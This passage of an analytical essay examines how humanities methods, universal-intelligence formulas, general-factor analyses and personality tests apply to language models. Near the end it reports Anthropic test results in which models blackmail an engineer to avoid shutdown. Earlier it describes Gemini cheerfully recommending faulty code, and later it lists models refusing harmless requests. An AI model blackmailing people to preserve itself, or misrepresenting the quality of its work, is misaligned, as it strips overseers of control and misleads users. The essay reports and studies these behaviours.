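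Berry also extends Richard Rogers's digital methods, in which researchers study digital media through the media's own features, by having chatbots do some of the analysis. He warns of "cognitive delegation", his term for leaving the interpretation to the machine. Suppose a sociologist asks a chatbot to find the themes in interviews about insecure work. It might offer "wellbeing" and "work-life balance", which sound reasonable but may come from management consultants and self-help books. The analysis would then leave out questions about power and capitalism without anyone having decided to.

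Berry's worry is plausible, but his example assumes that critical sociology has the right themes. An economist might object to different omissions. Where the training data is open, researchers could at least check the factual part of his suspicion by using the tracing tools that Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models to search for where the wording of the themes appears.

### Being there

Ethnographers study a group by taking part in its life, often for a year or more, and writing down what happens. Their authority rests on this first-hand experience. With a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to hold long conversations and record how both sides behave as the exchange develops. To show why length matters, Kommers and colleagues cite research in which a model's relationship-building behavior, such as validating the user's feelings, became apparent only after several turns, so a test with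 one question per conversation would have missed it.

Berry's account of building software with Google's Gemini resembles an ethnographer's field notes, although he presents it as an experiment in critical code studies. Gemini had dealt well with simple documents, so he assumed it could handle complicated ones. Its code became increasingly faulty, but it cheerfully recommended each new version, so he carried on with a plan that could not work. He calls this the competence effect, in which a chatbot's confidence hides its lack of ability. A benchmark would have recorded only the failed task, but Berry can also explain why the user persisted.

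His evidence comes from one person's sessions with one model, and models write much better code now. The same thing could still happen with a harder task, but somebody would have to observe it.

Fieldwork with a chatbot differs from fieldwork among people. Everything the ethnographer types becomes part of the text the model continues, so she can never observe a conversation she hasn't helped to write. Unless the product stores notes about her, the model starts afresh each time, so she can't build trust over repeated visits as she might with villagers. It may also be unclear whom she has met, since on some accounts the persona is only a role the model plays. However, she can go back and change a single remark to see how the reply changes, as an experimenter would.

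An ethnographer could also do fieldwork among the people who judge a model's answers. Rettberg could not immediately think of a good method for finding out how their judgements affect rhyme and metre in the model's poems. If the company allowed it, an ethnographer could sit beside these people and ask why they preferred one poem to another.

### Whether the humanities study only people

Two programmes are trying to give the humanities more influence over AI. Klein and colleagues address eight claims to AI researchers, beginning with "Models make words, but people make meaning". The more practical claims include that a small model trained on carefully chosen text may suit a question better than a large one, and that researchers should describe whose perspectives a dataset contains, since no dataset can represent everybody. Klein and colleagues also want computer scientists to work with humanities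 scholars, not just take their ideas.

The other programme, Doing AI Differently, is a collaboration between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Edinburgh and others. It has involved more than 150 researchers on six continents, according to UKRI's *Shaping AI design through the humanities*. In the programme's white paper, *Doing AI Differently*, Hemment and Kommers (2025) call for the humanities to be integral to AI development instead of an addition to it. The University of Edinburgh's *Why the Humanities must shape the future of AI* explains that this is because AI used to produce mainly numbers and now produces something closer to literature.

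In their later work on hermeneutics, Kommers and Hemment apply this to testing, advising evaluators to follow a model over several exchanges, include its users and take account of the cultural setting. One benchmark they cite compares the social norms that Chinese and American viewers apply to AI-generated videos.

The main goal of both programmes is to change how people build and judge AI. Klein and colleagues define humanities research as the study of people and the cultural objects they create. A language model counts as such an object, but they prefer to read its output for what it reveals about the cultures behind it rather than for anything the model "knows". On this approach, the humanities study models directly only as a by-product of studying people. But humanities research can also help to explain how a model behaves, as Heuser's comparison of the two versions of Llama shows.

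In *AI begins and thrives with the humanities*, the philosopher Elvis Imafidon rejects the restriction to people altogether. He points out that people have always sought knowledge from animals, trees, ancestors and supernatural beings, and that scholars of religion, history and philosophy have long studied how they do it. He finds in African philosophy an idea of "ecocentric intelligence", in which knowledge belongs to a whole community of human and non-human beings. On this view, AI is the community's latest non-human member, and researchers don't need to start by comparing it with an individual person.

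Imafidon doesn't set out a method, but the older scholarship suggests one. A historian of divination can describe who may consult an oracle, how they must phrase the question and what they say when the answer proves wrong, without deciding whether a god is speaking. She could ask the same questions about how people use a chatbot without deciding whether it thinks. Imafidon does propose a moral test, which is whether AI helps the wider community of beings to flourish. Researchers can use that test to judge a chatbot's effects, but not to explain its answers. To explain those, they also need to study the companies that train the chatbot, and scholarship on trees and ancestors offers less guidance on how to do that.

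## Can intelligence be defined and measured without reference to humans?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviours are valuable. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid that decision by counting every task a computer could set. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula with no reference to people or to any particular skill. The formula is still the best-known definition of its kind.

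In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. An environment can be a maze, an exam or a game of chess, and its rewards determine the goal. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
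- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
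- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

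Suppose, to keep the sum short, that only two environments exist, a switching game and chess. In the switching game, which Legg and Hutter use as an example, the agent can move up or down and earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of its previous move. Suppose also that the switching game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 6 (a real description would be far longer), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. A chess program that never switches earns 0 in the switching game and 0.9 in chess. A simple learning program earns 0.8 in the switching game and 0.1 in chess.

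- Chess program: 1/8 × 0 + 1/64 × 0.9 = 0.014
- Learning program: 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/64 × 0.1 = 0.102

The learning program scores higher, as Legg and Hutter intended. By their measure, IBM's chess champion Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess.

### The reference machine

Nobody can calculate the full score, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every program shorter than the one already found. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones do (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter accept this and distinguish a definition from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Researchers can still estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments, and Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical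 test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits. But each bit of difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, and the difference can vary between environments. For example, a second machine could have the rules of chess built in, so chess would take only 2 bits and the switching game 5.

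| Invented example | Weight of switching game | Weight of chess | Chess program's score | Learning program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.014 | 0.102 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.225 | 0.050 |

Both programs behave exactly as before, but now the chess program is the more intelligent one.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on a given machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a different one. Any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

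Their proof uses an environment that gives rewards normally as long as the agent follows one fixed policy, and never gives any again once the agent departs from it. One can always choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If the policy is to do nothing, an idle agent then gets a very high intelligence score.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and a researcher would be unlikely to choose one in good faith. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could require that a machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". That seems too harsh for comparisons between a very capable agent and a very limited one, since most sensible machines would probably give the same ranking. But it seems right for two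 agents with different strengths, such as the chess program and the learning program.

The formula leaves humans out, but a person still has to choose a machine, and that choice determines which tasks count most. Anyone who applied the formula to a chatbot would also have to decide what to reward, since an ordinary conversation has no score.

### How psychologists find a general factor

Psychologists usually work in the opposite direction. They start with test scores and ask how many abilities are needed to account for them. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, lies behind this pattern. A modern version of the calculation goes as follows:

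1. Give the same set of tests to many people.
2. Put the scores on a common scale and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. This sum is the first principal component, or general factor.
4. Divide the variation it captures by the total.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the general factor explains (1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 52% of the variance. This is within the usual human range of 40% to 60% (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). A related technique, factor analysis, first removes the part of each score that is specific to one test.

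Krakauer stresses that the factor is a statistical summary, and that showing a single capacity causes it requires further argument. As early as 1916, critics pointed out that test scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small processes and some of those processes were shared between tests.

### The same calculation on language models

The calculation doesn't require the test-takers to be human, so researchers can replace people with models and mental tests with benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) did this first in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but their sample was small and their statistical model fitted the data poorly.

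Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They couldn't get an acceptable fit when they grouped the scores by the abilities in a standard theory of human intelligence, but one broad factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading fitted well. A later study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), fitted its scores with only one factor.

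| | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but three of the four are higher than the usual human figure. At first sight, this makes models look more generally intelligent than people, in the sense that their abilities are more strongly correlated with each other.

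The single factor may have more ordinary explanations. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models tend to do better on every test, whereas psychologists test people who are more or less a random sample. Most models also learn from much the same text, and developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. The benchmarks themselves may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes the single factor it found as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac prefer to speak of achievement rather than intelligence, because the scores seem to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

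### Whether the factor is only scale

Larger models trained with more computing power do better on almost everything, so the general factor might simply reflect how much a developer spent. Kearns (2026) suspected something similar in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard and found that one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. Model size, meaning the number of parameters, accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

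So size matters a great deal, but scores on different tasks still correlate among models of the same size. Krakauer found something similar with release dates, which are a proxy for everything that improves over time. After he removed the release-date trend, the first component of his five benchmarks still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor disappears in a better statistical model. His model adds size as a cause of ability and allows for the 100% ceiling on benchmark scores, which makes the last few points harder to gain than those in the middle. It yields two large factors, which explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance. However, he got almost the same split (41% and 37%) from a version that allows for the ceiling but leaves size out. The single factor therefore seems to disappear from his data more because of the shape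 of the scoring scale than because of size.

Size is also only a rough guide to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because two models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, then used these to predict how models would do on more complex tasks. The predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or size, so the scores contain information that compute doesn't. Some of that information could be about how well developers use their compute, for example by choosing better training text. In that case, the factor would measure good engineering rather than the amount of compute.

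The first of the three components explained about 80% of the variance, but Ruan and colleagues predicted best when they used all three. A single number can therefore describe most of the differences between models and still leave out information that improves predictions.

In Krakauer's data, with the time trend removed, performance in competition mathematics correlated strongly with performance in graduate-level science (0.86), as did school arithmetic with writing code (0.90). School arithmetic and graduate science correlated much more weakly, at 0.47. This looks like two groups of abilities under a general one, as psychologists also find in people, though the data cover only 19 models.

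Krakauer's title refers to a more dramatic finding, that the first component explained less of the variance among newer models. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those of the following six months, and 64% after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The last figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm a second factor. If the decline were a real trend, it would mean that general intelligence in models was separating into specialized abilities.

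Krakauer reads too much into another result. When he subtracted the general factor from all five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and he takes some of these as signs of trade-offs between abilities. But the general factor gives almost equal weight to each benchmark, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that scores higher than the general factor predicts on one benchmark must therefore score lower than it predicts on others. This arithmetic alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

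### Rating the questions

A general factor depends on which models and benchmarks the researcher includes. Once every model passes a benchmark, the scores no longer vary, so the benchmark no longer contributes to the factor even though models still have the ability it tests. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating questions instead of comparing models, so a question's rating stays the same as models improve. They wrote rubrics for rating how much of each ability a question demands. Their collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that each question has 18 ratings, one for each kind of reasoning or knowledge, on a scale that starts at 0 for a negligible demand and runs past 5.

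The ratings can be used to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. In an invented example, one question demands reasoning at level 4 and knowledge at level 1, and another demands the reverse. A model that has failed most questions that need reasoning above level 3, but has coped with knowledge questions up to level 5, should get the first question wrong and the second right. A single overall score could not distinguish the two questions if they were equally hard on average. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make such predictions from the ratings, and report that it predicts well, even on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

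This is good evidence for the scales, but it doesn't make them independent of people. Zhou and colleagues chose abilities that are "meaningful for humans" because the scales are meant to explain to human readers where a system will fail. A model could also fail for a reason that none of the 18 scales covers. For instance, models take in text as tokens, so a question about the letters in a word may be harder for them than a rubric written with human readers in mind would suggest.

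### Easy questions that models get wrong

People who are good at hard problems rarely fail very easy ones, and we rely on this when we call someone intelligent. It is less safe to assume this of models. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two months later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that most people can answer. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

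Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's score on research-level mathematics. The questions come in families of four close variants. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and across a whole family, the best five averaged 86%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. For one of them, the gap between its score for being right at least once and its score for being right reliably was 80 percentage points.

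Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will give four right answers in a row only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The best five models also succeeded at least once in every family, so they seem able to answer such questions, but they do so less reliably than we would expect of a person with that ability. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks miss this unreliability because they measure the most a model can do.

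But the questions are not a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would strike people as absurd. The test shows that such failures exist and how consistently each model avoids them, but not how common they are. Psychologists could similarly make a test that people would do badly on by collecting optical illusions.

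Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions in seven categories, argues that a test of this kind should establish, independently of how models perform, that people can solve its questions. It still found consistent weaknesses in models. This makes it less likely that the visual errors on Humanity's First Exam are merely a product of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions.

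Someone who believes in a single general intelligence could reasonably attribute the visual errors to poor perception. A brilliant mathematician with poor eyesight might also miscount the mugs, and we would offer her glasses rather than revise our idea of intelligence. But poor perception doesn't explain the other 27%, which include failures in simple reasoning and in following instructions.

### Competence that human tests can hide

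Tests designed around people can also make models look worse than they are. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two ways this happens. Researchers may take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental to the test caused it. They may also dismiss a success because the model used a method that people don't.

An example of the first mistake comes from research on nested sentences such as "The key that the men near the door want is rusty", in which a reader has to connect "is" with "key" despite the nouns in between. Researchers had concluded that language models handle deeply nested sentences less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, containing much less than the human training, they did better than the people.

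Machine psychologists already distinguish between performance and competence. The new claim is that researchers apply this distinction unevenly. They know from experience what confuses people, so they make sure that human participants understand the task, but they have no such experience with models. Legg and Hutter would agree entirely about the second mistake, because they say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments.

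But a failure that disappears with a better prompt, unlike the errors of the mathematician with poor eyesight, still matters to a user who doesn't know that prompt. Whether to count it against the model depends on whether one wants to know what the model can do or what it will do. Kelly and colleagues want to know what it will do, and for that purpose an inconsistent success counts as a failure.

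### One concept of intelligence or several

The general factor is the best evidence for a single concept of intelligence. It appears in large samples of models and remains after controlling for release date, and scores on different tasks still correlate after controlling for model size. The factor can coexist with uneven performance on easy and hard questions, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models. If every model is equally bad at counting mugs, that weakness can't show up in any factor. Models may therefore differ from one another mainly along one dimension, while all of them differ from people in some other way.

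One number might therefore be enough to rank models, even if it would be a mistake to call that number intelligence in the human sense. Finding a strong general factor in both humans and models doesn't show that it is the same factor. Showing that would require measurement invariance, and Ilić and Gignac could not fit the standard human abilities to their models, which is evidence against invariance.

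The evidence for several concepts rather than one comes mostly from prediction. Ruan and colleagues predicted performance better with three components than with one, and the 18 ratings used by Zhou and colleagues also predict performance on new tasks. Neither result is conclusive, because the three components came from models that are now old, and a single rating of overall difficulty might predict nearly as well as the 18.

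Researchers could test whether describing models takes one concept of intelligence or several. They would take models with similar training compute but different training methods, and predict each model's success on new kinds of task, once from a single score and once from a profile of abilities. Some tasks should not involve images, so that poor vision can't decide the result, and each model should get the kind of instructions and practice that a human participant would get. If the single score predicts as well as the profile, one concept is enough for models. If the profile predicts better, and the same abilities appear in the next generation of models, then several concepts are needed, and some of them may have no human name.

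## Do personality and attitude tests measure the same thing in models as in people?

A personality questionnaire has no right answers to check a model's responses against, unlike a mathematics benchmark. If a model agrees that it "finds clever ways to do things", we learn something about it only if that answer goes together with its other answers and with how it behaves, as it does in people. Sühr and colleagues argued that researchers should not simply assume this, and many researchers have now tested it.

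### How a questionnaire becomes a measurement

Psychologists connect each question in a test to a trait with a simple equation, known as a factor model:

X = α + λξ + ε

- **X** is the answer to one question, for example on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).
- **ξ** is the person's level of the trait, such as extraversion, with the average person at 0.
- **α** is the answer to expect from somebody with an average level of the trait.
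- **λ** is the loading, which is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit.
- **ε** is everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misreading.

Suppose α is 3 and λ is 0.6 for "I talk to strangers at parties". Someone one unit more extraverted than average will tend to answer 3.6. For "I keep quiet among people I don't know", λ might be −0.6 with the same α, and that person will tend to answer 2.4. When psychologists calibrate a test, they keep the questions that load strongly on one trait and weakly on the others. They then check the selection on answers they set aside, because some questions fit a sample by chance.

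Measurement invariance, which any comparison of two groups requires, can be written in the same notation:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here F is the distribution of answers and g is the group a person belongs to. The equation means that once we know somebody's level of the trait, their group gives no further information about how they will answer. If a villager and a Londoner are equally extraverted but the village holds few parties, the villager will give a lower answer to "I often go to parties", and the test will underestimate how extraverted villagers are. Researchers look for this problem by comparing estimates of α and λ across groups. A weaker version of the condition requires only the loadings to match. The weakest, called configural invariance, requires only that the same questions group together.

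### A model that answers 4 to everything

Many questionnaires reverse the scoring on about half their questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher subtracts the answer to a reversed question from 6, so agreeing with "I keep quiet" lowers the extraversion score.

If a model answers 4 to every question, its ordinary questions score 4 and its reversed ones score 6 − 4 = 2, so its average is 3.0. In the human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the average scores for the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66. The model's average therefore looks like an ordinary person's, although the model has agreed both that it is outgoing and that it is shy. A model that answered all 1s or all 5s would also average 3.0.

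In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-question Big Five test to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number every time. They also worked out how to separate a trait from a habit of answering high or low. Let F be the average raw answer to the ordinary questions and R the average raw answer to the reversed ones. With a midpoint of 3, the trait estimate is 3 + (F − R)/2 and the bias estimate is (F + R)/2 − 3.

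| Invented example | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Extraverted person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Extraverted person who tends to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

F and R will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the 56 models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues use the formula (1 + ρ)/2 to convert a correlation ρ into the share of the variation due to bias. For neuroticism, this gives (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people and (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

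These shares describe how models differ from one another. A trait that every model had to the same degree would add nothing to them, so they can't show that models have no traits. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives some reason to take the possibility of shared traits seriously. It found that models, including GPT-5.4, mostly scored higher than people, and closer together, on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Developers may have trained their models towards the same pleasant profile. But the models that Meyer and colleagues tested clustered around the midpoint of each trait, where a respondent with no trait to express would also score.

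Most of those models were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models had a lower average bias than the open-weight models (0.23 against 0.48), but the average person's was only 0.09.

The bias can also make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists call a test reliable when the answers to its questions agree with one another, which they often measure with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic with a maximum of 1. On tests with few or no reversed questions, the models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a real trait. On balanced tests, it fell to around zero or below. Gambling tasks had the same problem. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will look like a risk-taker. Economists who infer preferences from a model's choices therefore need to balance their options as carefully as psychologists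 balance their questions.

### One question, put to people and to GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues compared GPT-4's loadings with human loadings from a published sample of 470 people. They gave GPT-4 a 60-question Big Five test 100 times and looked at the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is meant to measure open-mindedness.

| Loading of the item on | People | GPT-4 |
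|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring an item's loading on a trait gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item, but only about 6% in GPT-4's. In GPT-4, the item measures neuroticism almost as well as it measures open-mindedness.

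This is weaker evidence than it looks. The 470 people differed from one another in lasting ways, while the 100 runs of GPT-4 differed only because of chance, including its effect on earlier answers in the same conversation. The runs may not have differed in open-mindedness at all. Sühr and colleagues also had to drop 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, so the analysis left out its most consistent answers. They report that other ways of creating variation, such as assigning personas, did not produce measurement invariance either.

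Personas have given better results elsewhere. In the best-known study in favour of personality tests for models, Serapio-García and colleagues put randomly chosen character descriptions into the prompt so that one model could supply a whole sample of respondents. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test was reliable and valid for 8 of the 18 models in that study, and adds that the result may depend on which characters were chosen.

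Two later studies suggest why this works. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models received data about real people and answered a Big Five test on their behalf. Under most conditions, the questions grouped for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss as they do for people, though other models failed on particular questions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that a small Qwen model represents the relations between personality traits much as people do when they judge one another. So models seem to have learned from text which traits go together in people. A model told to play an outgoing character can use that knowledge to answer the other questions as an outgoing person would.

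If so, Serapio-García and colleagues validated the test for the characters a model plays. That is useful to a company that sells a chatbot with a fixed character, but it doesn't show that the model has a personality when nobody has assigned it one.

### Scores and behaviour

Psychologists use tests because the scores predict what people do. Jung and colleagues checked this for models with well-established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They gave the tests to 17 models and set 16 of them ordinary tasks in which the same attitudes could show:

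- **Sexism.** The models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with matching ages and occupations. The researchers counted stereotyped words, such as "ambitious" for men and "warm" for women.
- **Racism.** The models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who differed only in race. The researchers compared the neighbourhoods on income, unemployment and similar measures.
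- **Morality.** The models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who is underperforming.

Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But the models' test scores did not match their behaviour. For every attitude, the correlation between test scores and behaviour on the task was weakly positive or negative, so some of the models with the best scores behaved worst. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to score as less racist but recommend more unequal neighbourhoods to white and Black users. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between those recommendations grew from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

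The housing result is the more convincing of the two results on prejudice. With only 16 models, and little difference in how stereotyped their letters were, any correlation would be hard to find. The list of "warm" words also includes "him" and "her". Because "her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", letters about women will count as warmer whatever else is in them. This raises every model's sexism score, though it probably affects their ranking less.

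Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If they are right, which seems plausible, the test measures how well a model recognises a question about prejudice.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence that a model's description of itself can predict its behaviour. The team suspected that earlier studies had asked questions that were too general. Even in people, a Big Five score rarely correlates above 0.20 with a particular behaviour. Stated intentions do better, so the team used the theory of planned behaviour from social psychology, which predicts whether people will do something from their attitudes and intentions towards doing it. Before a card game, for example, a model rated the statement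 "I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of one about being cautious in general.

They tested 11 models, each under 54 combinations of settings and instructions. The correlations below show whether, for example, a model behaved more cautiously under the conditions in which it had described itself as more cautious.

| Kocielnik and colleagues: correlation of self-description with behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
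|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to social pressure) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.07 at most.

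But a questionnaire in the same conversation is part of the text the model continues, so it may influence the behaviour as well as predict it. For sycophancy, moving the questions to a separate conversation changed how the models behaved, and the correlation disappeared. The result for honesty mostly survived, although Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional. When the team pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B stayed consistent across conversations. Personas made the models' self-descriptions steadier but did not make their behaviour match.

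The implicit bias result was just as stable, but in the wrong direction. The more firmly a model's answers indicated that it would sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Such a score could predict behaviour only if the reader knew beforehand to reverse it. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern for racism.

A model's answers can therefore help predict what it will do, at least when the question concerns one specific behaviour that doesn't depend much on the conversation, but a personality is much broader than that.

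### What happens when developers train for the test

Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. The causal condition is hard to check in people because psychologists can rarely change somebody's personality to see whether the score changes too, but AI developers routinely change their models.

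*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind at Anthropic. The test placed a model in fictional dilemmas rather than giving it a questionnaire. In some of them, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training that gave the model reasons generalised further.

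Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3%. In the training examples for another experiment, the model helped users think through situations where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of cases that imitated the test.

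The same score can thus come from two different changes in a model. The model may have learned how to respond to a certain kind of dilemma, or something may have changed that also affects its behaviour in situations unlike the test, which is much closer to what we mean by a trait. Nobody can tell from the score which change occurred. Anthropic reports, in a post quoted by skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, whereas an earlier model resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The score alone would be poor evidence of better character, but Anthropic also saw improvements on its broader assessments, which are more informative because they cover other behaviour.

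Published questionnaires are even more exposed to this problem, since models have read both the questions and the answers that make a good impression.

The experiments are also evidence that models have some traits, and this evidence is more direct than psychologists usually have about people. If advising other people changes what a model does when its own shutdown is at stake, some of its behaviour in different situations must have a common cause.

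### Repairing the tests or starting from behaviour

The easiest remedy is to repair the human test. Researchers can balance the questions, estimate the bias separately and then check the scores against behaviour, as psychologists do when they translate a test for another country. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the questions, which would avoid the need to write new ones, though nobody has tested this yet. With a repaired test, researchers would no longer mistake a model's preference for the number 4 for a personality trait, but the test could still include questions about traits that models don't have.

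In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) kept the questionnaire format but replaced human personality traits with 300 new items about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Every factor had an alpha of at least 0.93, which is excellent by the usual standards of internal consistency.

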